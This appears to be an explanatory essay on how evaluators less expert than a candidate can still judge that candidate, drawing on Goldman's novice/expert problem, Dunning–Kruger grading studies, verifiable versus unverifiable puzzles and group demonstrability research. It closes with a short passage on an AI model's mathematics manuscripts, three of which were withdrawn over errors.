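# How well less expert committees pick candidates more capable than themselves

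## What is the problem of judging someone who knows more than you?

People often have to choose someone more capable than themselves. Employers hire specialists whose work they could not do, panels of scientists award research money, professors appoint colleagues, and juries decide which of two expert witnesses to believe. People have also begun to choose AI systems for work that the systems may do better than they can. In each case, an evaluator (the person, committee or AI model that has to choose) judges a candidate (the person, piece of work or AI system being considered). The capability gap is the amount by which the candidate's ability in the relevant field exceeds the evaluator's. Nobody can observe ability directly, so evaluators rely on proxies, which are visible signs such as a degree, a test score or a confident manner. Philosophers have argued over whether such a choice can be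 rational, and psychologists who study hiring have tried to measure how well it turns out.

In Plato's *Charmides* (1927 translation), Socrates asks whether a man who is not a doctor could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. He and Critias are testing a definition of temperance as a "science of science", a knowledge of knowledge itself, and Socrates wants to know what use it would be. A man who had it but knew no medicine could tell, at most, that the doctor had some kind of knowledge. To find out whether it was medical knowledge, he would have to look at cases of health and disease and check whether what the doctor said about them was true and what the doctor did was right. He could check neither without knowing medicine himself. Socrates concludes that only a doctor can examine a doctor, because a person can pick out only "one's fellow-artist, as craftsmen usually can".

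The argument holds for tests that judge a doctor's words and treatments on their medical merits, but a patient's family needs no medical knowledge to see whether the patient got out of bed again. Recovery is a noisy sign of a doctor's skill, since people recover under bad doctors and die under good ones, but it is still a sign. Much of the later philosophy is about how many such signs there are and how well a layperson can judge by them.

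### Goldman's novice and two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem its modern form. A novice hears two self-described experts contradict each other and has to decide which of them to believe. He lacks the time, money or talent to become an expert before he must decide. Experts judging other experts are in a different position. A scientist can compare a colleague's opinions with her own and rate the colleague lower where they differ, a method that the philosopher Philip Kitcher called calibration. The novice has no opinions in the field, or none that he trusts enough to use this way. Goldman allows that people can be novices to different degrees, which matters for committees because many fall somewhere between novice and expert. A physics department can calibrate to some extent when it appoints a physicist, but a hospital's lay trustees can hardly do so when they appoint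 a surgeon.

Goldman defines an expert as someone who has extensive true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. Knowing more than most people is not enough, because where nearly everyone is wrong, a person can do that by avoiding a few common errors. Reputation is not enough either, since the public can mistake a non-expert for an expert. Grundmann, in a chapter also titled *Experts*, objects that definitions based on true belief and reliable answers count some non-experts as experts. His example is Max, who knows no mathematics but gives excellent answers because he gets them all immediately from a friend who is a famous mathematician. Grundmann therefore defines experts by the evidence they hold and their skill in reasoning from it. The distinction matters to an evaluator because a candidate who passes on other people's answers can look just like one who works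 them out, as long as those people are available.

Grundmann also distinguishes between telling experts from frauds and judging which of two real experts is better. Selection committees mostly do the second, because others, usually universities or previous employers, have already screened out most of the frauds.

How much the novice can do for himself depends on which statements he can check. Goldman calls a statement esoteric when it belongs to the field and the novice cannot tell from his own knowledge whether it is true, either because he does not understand the vocabulary or because he understands the statement but cannot test it. Statements he can check are exoteric. The same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. The claim that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, was esoteric for an ordinary person in 2000, but anyone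 outside in Santa Fe that day will be able to check it.

Most of an expert's argument consists of esoteric statements, which limits what a novice can learn from hearing it. In what Goldman calls direct justification, the listener accepts a conclusion because he can see for himself that the premises are true and support it. Novices can rarely do this. Indirect justification is less demanding. The listener watches how two experts argue, infers which of them knows more, and believes that one. Similarly, a juror who did not see the crime can judge an eyewitness by learning whether she was at the scene and how good her eyesight is.

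### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five sources from which a novice could draw evidence of this indirect kind, beginning with the experts' own arguments. If one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of her rival's evidence, and the rival never rebuts hers, the novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are any good, but the pattern is some indication that she has more information. Goldman concedes that quick, smooth replies may instead come from coaching, and he cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer on the market for a convincing demeanour. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. The prediction has no data behind it, and "every time" is surely too strong, but it is hard to see how a novice would notice when this had happened.

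Agreement among other experts is easier to observe. If two laboratories reach the same result by separate experiments, each result supports the other. But a guru's followers add no evidence by repeating what the guru says, however many of them there are, so the number of experts who agree is little evidence by itself. Levy adds that scientists properly rely on one another all the time for methods, data and background theory, and that only someone in the field can tell when they rely on one another too much.

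Third parties can also appraise an expert, most familiarly through credentials. A medical degree shows that established doctors once judged the holder competent, but they may have done so long ago. Grundmann mentions Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS. A worse difficulty is regress, because anyone who relies on the examiners needs some reason to trust them. Levy notes that in long-running disputes, both sides can produce people with excellent credentials.

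An expert's interests and biases are often the easiest things for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison, by Mark Friedberg and colleagues, of published studies of new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may prefer to pay for studies of drugs that already look promising. A novice is in a much worse position when a whole field shares a bias, because he has no unbiased expert to compare with the others. Lack of bias also doesn't show that someone knows the subject.

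Goldman thinks the best evidence may be a candidate's track record, meaning past results on tasks whose outcomes are now known. An astronomer predicts the date of an eclipse when novices cannot yet check it, but on the day they can see whether the prediction was right. After several such successes, they can infer that the astronomer has a method, even if they don't know what it is. Luck is a poor explanation when there were very many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the one medicine out of tens of thousands that relieves an ailment. Track records are also at least the start of an answer to Socrates, and they offer a way out of the regress that affects credentials. Experts whom novices have verified this way can train and vouch for other people, so the chain of appraisals ends in something novices saw for themselves.

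Track records are often hard to get. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to collect the past results of two expert witnesses. Grundmann points out that history, mathematics and philosophy make few predictions that an outsider could watch come true, and that many scientific predictions come true only in laboratories, in a form that laypeople cannot interpret. People can also misread what a visible success shows. In Levy's example, a mechanic replaces the brake pads on a car. If the new pads work well, that is good evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but poor evidence that the old ones needed replacing.

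### Is lay trust blind?

Goldman was answering the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's trust in an expert is blind. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig 1985) argued that the layperson has not carried out the inquiry behind the expert's belief, and often could not. He cannot assess the evidence from that inquiry and may not even understand it. By asking the right questions he might expose "a few quacks, phonies, or incompetents, but only the more obvious ones". He can ask one doctor about another, but then he is relying on more experts than before. Hardwig still thought that the rational layperson defers, and that even the lesser of two experts gives him a better opinion than his own. Hardwig (1991) called such trust "at least partially blind" and then, as Goldman observes, dropped the qualification.

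Goldman replies that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have his own reasons, drawn from the five sources, for thinking that hers are good, or better than her rival's. The two philosophers are closer than the word "blind" suggests, since Hardwig wrote in 1985 that the layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. They disagree about how well such second-hand reasons can distinguish one expert from another.

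Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, describe a defence of Hardwig that Miller published in 2015. A scientist believes a colleague's report of a discovery. The colleague's evidence is sound in one version of the story and defective in another, but the scientist has the same grounds for trusting the colleague in both. If he gains knowledge only when the evidence is sound, then the difference depends on evidence that the colleague has and he cannot see. This argument is about what counts as knowledge, and it doesn't make the scientist's grounds less useful in practice. If colleagues with similar records are right nine times in ten, he does well to rely on them.

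Levy's objection is more worrying in practice. He accepts that people use all five sources and often choose well with them. But he argues that in disputes that persist, applying any of the five takes the expertise that the novice lacks. People instead extend their trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, so someone who started by trusting the wrong people will apply the same criteria and stay wrong. His main cases are climate change and COVID, where sincere disagreement or deliberate obfuscation has kept the signs of expertise ambiguous. He grants that disputes tend not to last where a record is plain to everyone. A hiring committee seldom faces an organised campaign to obscure those signs, although candidates have good reason to make their own look better.

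A committee also needs less than these philosophers ask for. It only has to do better than drawing lots, by enough to justify the effort, even if it doesn't know who is best. Researchers can try to measure how much better it does.

### What a good judge of candidates is worth

Researchers check a choice against a criterion, a later outcome such as job performance or citations. Validity is the correlation between a proxy or a judgment and the criterion; *Terms to Remember*, the glossary of a university textbook, defines the validity coefficients of selection tests in the same way. A validity of 0 means the ratings don't help predict the outcome, and a validity of 1 means they predict it perfectly. Reliability is how closely independent evaluators of the same candidate agree.

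Evaluators who share a prejudice can agree with one another and all be wrong, so their ratings can be reliable without being valid. Low agreement, in turn, doesn't prove that a panel's members can't judge ability, because even quite useful evaluators agree rather little when their errors are independent. For example, if two people's ratings each correlate 0.4 with ability, their ratings will correlate only 0.16 with each other (0.4 × 0.4).

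To see what a given validity buys, suppose that ten candidates apply and the committee takes the one it rates highest. Measure both ability and ratings in standard deviations from the average of the pool. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a committee with perfect judgment would get someone at that level. An imperfect committee also has a favourite, whose *rating* is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, but only part of that height is ability. When the validity is *r*, a candidate whose rating is *z* standard deviations above average has an expected ability of *r* × *z*. Hence:

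expected ability of the candidate chosen = validity × 1.54

| Validity | Expected ability of the one chosen (standard deviations above average) | Share of the pool below that level | Chance that the one chosen is below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 62% | about 38% |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 73% | about 26% |
| 1 | 1.54 | 94% | about 0.1% |

The calculation assumes that ability and ratings are jointly normal (so expected ability rises linearly with the rating), that the ten candidates are independent draws from one pool, and that the favourite accepts the offer. It also treats the criterion as an accurate measure of ability, which citations and supervisors' ratings are not. In a field where a few people produce most of the important work, a normal curve would describe ability poorly and the stakes of the choice would differ.

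Within those limits, better judgment helps more than a longer list of applicants. Doubling the validity doubles the result, while doubling the number of candidates from five to ten raises the multiplier only from 1.16 to 1.54, or about a third. The formula doesn't include the evaluators' own ability, so a capability gap does harm here only insofar as it lowers validity. Novices with a sound record of the candidates' past work could in principle choose better than experts who trusted their impressions, though it takes evidence to show whether they do.

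The evidence is hard to collect because researchers can find out how the chosen candidates turned out, but hardly ever how the rejected ones would have done. The chosen candidates' ratings bunch together at the top, and a correlation shrinks when one of its two variables barely varies. This distortion, called range restriction, can be large. If a committee's ratings have a validity of 0.4 across a big pool, under the same assumptions as before, and the committee takes the top tenth, the correlation between rating and ability within that group would be only about 0.18. An observer who saw only that group would dismiss a useful judgment as nearly worthless. Statisticians can correct for this if they know how widely the ratings varied in the whole pool, but if they have to guess, the corrected validity is partly a guess too.

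### Seeing, choosing and trusting

Even a committee that recognises the strongest applicant may pass her over because she would outshine its members, cost too much, or alter the balance of a department. In the ten-candidate example, the second-highest of ten draws lies on average 1.00 standard deviations above the mean. A committee with a validity of 0.4 that always chose its second favourite would therefore appoint someone with an expected ability 0.40 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.62 if it chose its favourite. Researchers who find disappointing appointments cannot tell from the outcomes alone whether the committee misjudged the candidates or judged them correctly and chose someone else.

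Evaluators also have to judge whether they can trust the candidate's intentions. Levy's mechanic may be very good with brake pads and still sell new ones to people who do not need them. Of Goldman's five sources, evidence of interests and biases bears on this most directly. A perfect record of predicting eclipses shows that an astronomer can get the date right, but not that she would report it honestly if she stood to gain by lying. Hardwig insisted on deference to experts, but he allowed laypeople to refuse it if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He also noticed that these suspicions matter far more between a layperson and an expert than between equals, who can test each other's arguments and so tend to expose bias and bad faith. The layperson has to accept the argument largely as given, and as the capability gap widens, he depends more on the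 candidate's good faith and has fewer ways to check it.

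## Can people recognise performance better than their own?

Socrates's view that only a doctor can examine a doctor has a modern version that psychologists can test. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued that the skills people need to do something well are often the same skills they need to tell whether anyone has done it well. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar will write ungrammatical sentences and fail to notice the errors in her own work and in other people's. The paper became famous for finding that people who do badly on a test tend to think they did rather well, a pattern now called the Dunning–Kruger effect. Its findings about judging other people matter more for choosing candidates.

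### Grading other people's grammar

Kruger and Dunning gave 84 Cornell students a grammar test of 20 questions. Each question showed a sentence with part underlined, and the student chose whether to keep that part or replace it with one of four rewordings. Four to six weeks later, the researchers brought back the 17 students in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter. Each graded five other students' tests, estimating how many answers were right. The five tests had the same average score and spread of scores as the whole group's, and the researchers told the graders so.

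The capability gap is unusually clear here. The low scorers averaged 9.2 correct answers, compared with 13.3 for the whole group, so they were mostly grading work better than their own. The high scorers averaged 16.4 and were mostly grading weaker work.

On average, the low scorers' grades correlated 0.37 with the true scores, and the high scorers' grades correlated 0.66. The low scorers were off by about 3.5 questions per test and the high scorers by about 1.8. If we treat the correlations as validities and apply the formula from the previous section to a choice among five candidates, the high scorers would pick someone about 0.77 standard deviations above average. The low scorers would pick someone about 0.43 above, which is still better than a lottery would do.

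With only 36 graders, these figures are rough. The low scorers may also have been careless people who rushed both the test and the grading. Another of the paper's experiments makes carelessness less likely to be the full explanation. The researchers trained a random half of 140 students in a type of logic problem for about ten minutes. The training helped low scorers see how badly they had done, though they were judging their own answers rather than someone else's.

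After the grading, the students rated themselves again. The high scorers raised their estimate of their own test from about the 70th percentile to the 80th, closer to the actual 89th. Kruger and Dunning think they had assumed that their classmates also knew the right answers, until they saw that many didn't. Seeing better work did not help the low scorers judge themselves. They were actually at the 10th percentile, but raised their estimate from the 61st to the 65th, a change small enough to be due to chance. Evaluators who mark a candidate's better answers as mistakes will not learn from those answers that the candidate is more capable than they are.

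### Perfect scores that looked average

Dunning later studied how people judge the best performers. In an interview, SmartPlanet's *Q&A*, he described experiments in which people took a test of logical reasoning and then estimated how many of 20 questions other students had answered correctly. They recognised someone who got about 4 right, but on average they estimated that someone who got all 20 right had scored 12 or 13. Offering them up to $50 for correct estimates did not make them more accurate, which suggests that they were unable to see the difference, not just unwilling to try. Dunning added that people agree on who the worst performers are but not on who the best are.

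Little information about these results is public. Dunning gave no sample size in the interview, and in August 2025 his *Vita* still listed a paper on the subject, *The Cassandra quandary*, as in preparation (Dunning, 2025). In *On Identifying Human Capital*, Dunning (2015) reviewed research on what he calls the "flawed evaluator" and concluded that most people fail to recognise genius in others, and that organisations have trouble recognising their most expert members.

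"Fail to recognise" could mean to underrate a better performance or to rank it too low. A grader who gives a 12 to a candidate who deserves a 20 has badly underrated him, but she may still have ranked him first. A selection committee mostly needs the order, and the averages Dunning reported don't establish how often graders got the order right.

### Judging by one's own answers

Dunning's explanation is that people compare a candidate's answer with their own. If the two differ, they assume the candidate is wrong, because they believe their own answer. A simple model illustrates what would happen if evaluators always did this.

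Suppose an evaluator has answered 12 of 20 questions correctly, and she marks a candidate's answer right only when it matches hers. A perfect candidate matches her on the 12 questions she got right, so she gives him 12. A candidate with 4 right answers, scattered at random, will share 60 per cent of them with her on average. If their wrong answers never coincide, she gives him an average of 2.4. On average, she underrates all candidates by the same proportion, so their scores are closer together but still in the right order.

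In practice, wrong answers sometimes do coincide. On a question with five options, two people who both choose wrongly and at random will pick the same wrong option one time in four. If *a* is the share of questions the evaluator got right, *k* the number the candidate got right, and *q* the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide, then:

expected grade = *a* × *k* + *q* × (1 − *a*) × (20 − *k*)

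For the evaluator with 12 right answers (*a* = 0.6), the expected grades are:

| Candidate's true score | Wrong answers never coincide | They coincide one time in four | They always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| 12 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 10.4 |
| 16 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

In the column for one time in four, graders mark the weak candidate accurately and take the perfect one for a 12, which is close to what Dunning described. If graders were comparing candidates' answers with their own, that would also explain why his figure was "12 or 13". The 45 Cornell students who took a 20-question logic test for the 1999 paper averaged 12.9, and if Dunning's later participants were about as good, a perfect candidate would have matched their answers about 13 times. Dunning's report that participants graded the weak candidate accurately counts against a rival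 explanation, that unsure graders guess something near the average for everybody. Such graders would have overrated the candidate with 4 right as well as underrating the perfect one.

The model fits the grammar study less well. If wrong answers were random, a low scorer with 9 right answers who marked answers right only when they matched their own would give an average test about 7, which is off by more than 6 questions. The real low scorers were off by 3.5. Either they sometimes gave credit for answers they wouldn't have chosen, or they and their classmates often chose the same wrong answers.

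If evaluators' and candidates' mistakes are independent, evaluators who underrate the best candidates will still usually choose correctly. Suppose the evaluator with 12 right has to choose between two candidates who are better than her, one perfect and one with 16 right. Suppose also that when she and a candidate both get a question wrong, they give the same answer one time in four. She will grade the perfect candidate higher about 88 per cent of the time, grade the two equally about 9 per cent, and prefer the weaker one only about 3 per cent. However, she will think the gap between them is about half its true size, which matters if the better candidate costs more.

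### Why shared mistakes do more harm than ignorance

Now suppose another candidate answers 12 questions correctly and makes the same eight mistakes as the evaluator. Because all his answers match hers, she gives him 20 out of 20 and rejects the perfect candidate, to whom she gave only 12.

Ignorance alone would not have caused this mistake. If she had known which eight questions she couldn't answer, she could have left them out, and both candidates would have scored 12 out of 12. She would then have had to toss a coin or look for other evidence, but she would not have been confidently wrong. If she had guessed at random on those eight questions, very few candidates would have matched her guesses.

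Candidates can give the same wrong answers as the evaluator without copying her, because some questions have one tempting wrong answer that nearly everybody who misses the question picks. If every question were like that, the evaluator with 12 right would give the candidate with 4 right a grade of 8.8, not far below the perfect candidate's 12. An evaluator with only 8 right would get the order backwards, giving the perfect candidate 8 and the candidate with 4 right about 11.2. In the model, better candidates get higher expected grades only when *a* is greater than *q* × (1 − *a*). The evaluator only has to do better than guessing if there are five options and wrong answers are random, but she has to get more than half the questions right if each has one tempting wrong answer.

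A committee can reduce the problem if its members make different mistakes, but not if they all learned the same wrong thing. Dunning (2015) warns that relying on the "wisdom of crowds" can mislead an organisation when too few people identify the best idea. One member who can show the others that an answer is right may still persuade them.

Expert evaluators make fewer mistakes than non-experts, but they may be just as confident in the ones they make. Yuhan Han and Dunning quizzed experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment, and asked how confident they were in each answer. According to a summary by the John Templeton Foundation, which supported the project, the experts were less overconfident on average, but only because they got more answers right. When they were wrong, they were at least as confident as the non-experts. An expert panel that is wrong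 on a point may therefore be slow to consider that a candidate who disagrees could be right.

In the matching model, the evaluator has an answer to every question. In practice she often has none, particularly when judging open-ended work, and is then more likely to give too much credit. Dunning (2011), in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, describes an experiment he ran with Deanna Caputo in which psychology graduate students criticised the methods of four studies. The researchers had planted flaws in the studies and varied their number. The number of flaws the students missed did not affect how well they thought they had done, but they lowered their ratings of most of their skills after learning what they had missed.

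More recent work supports this. In a talk published as Patton and Dunning (2026), in *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?*, Dunning described showing one group of people a set of scientific headlines and another group the same headlines reversed. If people had no general leaning towards belief, the share answering "true" should have averaged 50 per cent across the two versions, but it was well over half. People who knew more science were somewhat better at spotting true statements, but their main advantage was in rejecting false ones. Less expert evaluators can thus reject a candidate's good answers when these conflict with their own mistaken beliefs, and accept the same candidate's bad answers on matters where they have no belief.

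### The dispute over the Dunning–Kruger effect

Critics have argued that the Dunning–Kruger effect is largely a statistical artefact. Most of this dispute concerns self-assessment rather than how well people judge others.

One objection, from Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller in 2002, combines regression to the mean with people's habit of rating themselves above average. People who are extreme on one measure tend to be less extreme on another that correlates with it imperfectly, so those with the lowest test scores will tend to give self-estimates nearer the average, even if they are no worse at judging themselves than anyone else. The average self-estimate is also too high. Fortune (2023) cites research in which 93 per cent of Americans considered themselves better drivers than average and 90 per cent of teachers thought they were more skilled than their peers.

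On average, students who took the logic test in the 1999 paper put their reasoning ability at the 66th percentile. If every student had answered 66, the bottom quarter, who were actually at the 12th percentile, would have overestimated themselves by 54 points, and the top quarter, at the 86th, would have underestimated themselves by 20. The actual errors were 56 and 12 points. A class whose members knew nothing about their own standing, and all gave themselves the same above-average rating, would have produced much the same graph.

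Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman raised a different objection in 2006. They gave people easy and difficult versions of tasks such as trivia quizzes and asked how they had done compared with others. Nearly everyone claimed to have done well on the easy versions, so the low scorers looked very overconfident. On the difficult versions nearly everyone claimed to have done badly, which made the low scorers look accurate and left the high scorers far off. On this view, all groups are about equally bad at judging where they rank, and which group appears less accurate depends on the difficulty of the task.

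Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, including both Dunning and Kruger, replied in *Why the unskilled are unaware* (2008) with data from real exams and debates. In a class of psychology students, the bottom quarter thought they had scored 30.4 out of 40 on an exam when they had scored 22.2. The researchers used a second exam to estimate how much of a student's score was luck. Correcting for this reduced the overestimate only from 8.4 points to 7.2. At a university debating tournament, where debaters got no results until the preliminary rounds were over, the bottom quarter thought they had won 59 per cent of their matches when they had won 22 per cent. In three further studies, low scorers still overestimated themselves when given incentives to be accurate.

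This is a good answer to the claim that unreliable tests produced the whole effect. It also partly answers Burson and her colleagues, because a student can estimate her own exam score without knowing how anyone else did. It is weaker evidence that low scorers are *especially* bad at judging themselves. The top quarter in the exam study estimated their scores at 32.9, only 2.5 points above the bottom quarter's estimate, though their true scores were 12.6 points higher. We would also see estimates this flat if nobody had much idea of their score and everyone guessed high. The team has stronger evidence from a separate analysis, in which they found that low scorers' misjudgments came mainly from errors about their own performance, not their peers'.

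These objections mostly don't apply to the grammar-grading result. It depends on how closely each grader's marks followed the true scores, and overrating oneself cannot produce a difference in that. Luck in the tests being graded should have affected both groups alike, since both graded tests with the same average and spread. Some of the low scorers had probably just had a bad day on the original test, but that would have made the two groups more alike and the difference between them harder to detect. The remaining objection is that the study was small.

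Regression matters more for Dunning's perfect scorers. Nobody can overrate a score of 20 out of 20, so any errors made some underrating inevitable. Regression doesn't explain why people graded the weakest candidates accurately, since random errors should have pushed those grades up.

Task difficulty affects graders differently when they count right answers. They don't have to guess where anyone ranks, so the confusion that Burson and her colleagues found does not arise. But a harder test makes the evaluator's own answers worse, and if she relies on them, she judges everyone else's less accurately. In the matching model, an evaluator who gets 18 questions right on an easy test gives a perfect candidate 18, and if she gets only 8 right on a hard one, she gives him 8. She might judge him more accurately if he could explain his answers.

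## When can a non-expert check work they could not produce?

The grader in the matching model could test a candidate's answer only against her own, but for some questions she can check an answer without working it out herself. Suppose someone asks her which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to 8,633. If she tries dividing by each prime number in order, she won't succeed until the 24th, which is 89. If a candidate tells her that the answer is 89 × 97, she can confirm it with one multiplication, without having to trust him.

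Finding the factors of a number means searching through many possibilities, but a proposed answer can be checked by multiplying the factors together. With bigger numbers, the search becomes much longer and the multiplication only a little longer. Checking loses this advantage when a claim is about all the possibilities. A delivery driver can easily confirm that a route visits every address on her list, but to confirm that no other route is shorter, she may have to compare it with a huge number of others.

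### Two puzzles that were equally hard to solve

Amir, Amir and colleagues (2018), in *The more the merrier?*, gave people one of two kinds of puzzle. One was to find a loop through a network that visited every point exactly once. The other was to pick a move that guaranteed a win in Geography, a game in which two players take turns moving to an unused neighbouring point and a player who gets stuck loses. Only about 18 per cent solved the hard version of either puzzle. Each participant then saw a correct solution, a wrong one and their own, and accepted or rejected each.

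Among people who had failed to solve the route puzzle, 88 per cent accepted the correct route and 94 per cent rejected the wrong one. Among those who had failed at the game Geography, only 36 per cent accepted the winning move and 45 per cent rejected the losing one. This is worse than chance, since they accepted the losing move more often (55 per cent) than the winning one. A person can check a route by following it, but to check a move she has to consider every reply the opponent could make, every answer to each reply, and so on to the end of the game.

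The researchers used these results to simulate groups that decided by majority without any discussion. On the route puzzle, larger groups did better. On Geography, groups improved up to 12 members, because somebody was more likely to have found the winning move, and then got worse, because a majority was less likely to recognise it. Adding members helps in the long run only if the average member judges solutions correctly more than half the time. If a share *s* of members can solve the problem and always judge correctly, and the others judge correctly with probability *v*, the condition is:

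*s* + (1 − *s*) × *v* > ½

When 18 per cent can solve the problem, *v* has to be above about 39 per cent. The share who recognised a winning move was 36 per cent, just below that. A committee that cannot check a candidate's work may therefore get worse as it adds members who can't either. However, nobody in this study could explain to the others why a move would win.

### When one correct person is enough

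Demonstrability is how far people who have a correct answer can show that it is correct to others who could not have found it. The psychologists Laughlin and Ellis set out four conditions for it in 1986, which Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, summarise:

1. The group agrees on a system, such as arithmetic, for deciding what counts as correct.
2. The group has enough information to work out the answer within that system.
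3. Members who don't have the answer know enough to recognise it when somebody proposes it.
4. A member who does have it is able and willing to show the others why it is correct, and has time to do so.

Demonstrability thus depends on the people as well as the problem. A mathematician may be able to demonstrate a theorem to her department but not to the university's trustees.

When an answer is easy to demonstrate, as in algebra, one correct member can usually convince the whole group, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". For vocabulary, analogies and general knowledge, a correct member typically needs one supporter ("truth-supported wins"). On matters of judgment, such as a jury's verdict, the larger faction usually prevails. Levine and Smith say this happens because a majority has more arguments and speaking time and can reward and punish dissenters socially, because people feel insecure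 in a minority, and because everyone wants to reach agreement.

The difference is large. Suppose that each of five committee members has a one in five chance of finding the right answer, independently of the others:

| How the group decides | Correct members needed | Chance that the group is right |
|---|---|---|
| Truth wins | 1 | 67% |
| Truth-supported wins | 2 | 26% |
| Majority wins | 3 | 6% |

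An expert candidate facing a less expert panel is in much the same position as the only member of a group who has the right answer. If he can show the panel that his answer is correct, it matters little that none of them could have found it.

Groups can also have enough information to choose well but fail to use it. Levine and Smith describe experiments in which a group chooses between two job candidates. Every member knows the facts in favour of the weaker candidate, but the facts in favour of the stronger one are split among them. Groups tend to discuss what everybody knows and choose the weaker candidate. They do this less often when they believe the task has a demonstrably correct answer.

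Showing that something is false is often easier than showing that it is true. In one of Laughlin's tasks, groups try to guess a hidden rule about playing cards, such as "diamonds", by testing one card at a time. A single card can refute a guess, but several rules may fit all the cards seen so far. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working alone. The groups did as well as the best of the four individuals at rejecting implausible rules, but only as well as the second best at finding correct ones.

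### Do arguments win, or confidence?

When a group settles on the correct answer, the members who had it may have persuaded the others with better arguments or by sounding more confident. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tried to separate these two explanations in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*.

They first removed the signs of confidence. In Paris, 42 students solved three problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though many people say 10. After each problem, the student read an earlier participant's printed argument. Students who had answered wrongly and read a correct argument switched to the right answer in 18 of 40 cases. Those who had answered correctly and read an argument for the wrong answer switched in none of 35 cases.

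A larger online experiment used a puzzle about three people. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, who is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say they cannot tell without knowing whether Linda is married. Of 166 people who gave that answer, 65 changed their minds after reading one correct argument, and 62 of those could then explain the answer properly. The more confident half were no less willing to switch than the others. When the researchers altered the puzzle so that the same argument no longer worked, only 1 of 26 people accepted it, so the wording alone had not persuaded those who switched.

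The researchers then had students in Neuchâtel try the same puzzle alone and afterwards discuss it in groups of three to five. The share who solved it rose from 22 per cent alone to 63 per cent after discussion. In 11 groups at least one member had the right answer beforehand, and all 11 adopted it, including five in which one person had to persuade everybody else. In four of the 11, the most confident member had been wrong. Afterwards, 31 of the 55 students whose groups had succeeded solved two new puzzles of the same kind by themselves.

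The researchers left out one group that rejected a member's correct answer. Its members had argued that widowers and people in civil unions may be neither "married" nor "not married". They understood the logic but did not accept the categories, so the group did not meet Laughlin and Ellis's first condition.

In one of the three arithmetic problems that the researchers gave to groups of French ten-year-olds, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He makes €20, but many people say €10. Only 8 of the 13 groups where somebody had the right answer settled on it, compared with 14 of 15 for the other two problems, and confident children with the wrong answer often won the argument. Trouche and colleagues suggest that children could show why €20 was right but not what was wrong with €10. A candidate who disagrees with a panel may likewise have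 to explain the panel's mistake as well as defend his own answer.

Good arguments can beat confidence when somebody makes them, but confidence played a bigger role in other experiments. Trouche and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. When the more confident partner was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs adopted the wrong answer. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, found that the only group member with the right answer sometimes kept quiet because they weren't sure of it. Some of these people may have guessed, and so had no argument to offer.

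The capability gap in all these studies was small. The participants were mostly similar to one another, and the winning argument took a sentence or two.

### Demonstrability at work

Bonner, Shannahan and colleagues (2022), in *The Theory and Measurement of Expertise-Based Problem Solving in Organizational Teams*, argue that the original conditions suit lasting workplace teams poorly, because members vary in expertise and the tasks have many parts. They revised the conditions and built a questionnaire to measure them. According to Niccum's *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022), the researchers wrote 42 statements, including one about whether the group had a shared understanding of its aims. About 200 people rated how well each statement fitted the four conditions, and the researchers kept the best 12. About 200 other people then used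 these to rate a team they had worked in.

The questionnaire could show a manager whether a team lacks information or whether its junior members don't speak up. But it relies on the members' own impressions, and a team that confidently agreed on a wrong answer might rate itself highly.

Nathan Meikle, one of the researchers, gives the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. At a meeting, Feynman clamped a piece of the rubber used in the booster rockets' seals and put it in iced water. When he released it, it did not spring back at once. Everyone in the room could see that cold rubber would seal badly, even without understanding materials science. They still needed other evidence that a failed seal had destroyed the shuttle.

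### Proofs that no mathematician had found

A recent case in mathematics involves a very large capability gap. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The company withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated one paper's argument and a construction that the other two depended on.

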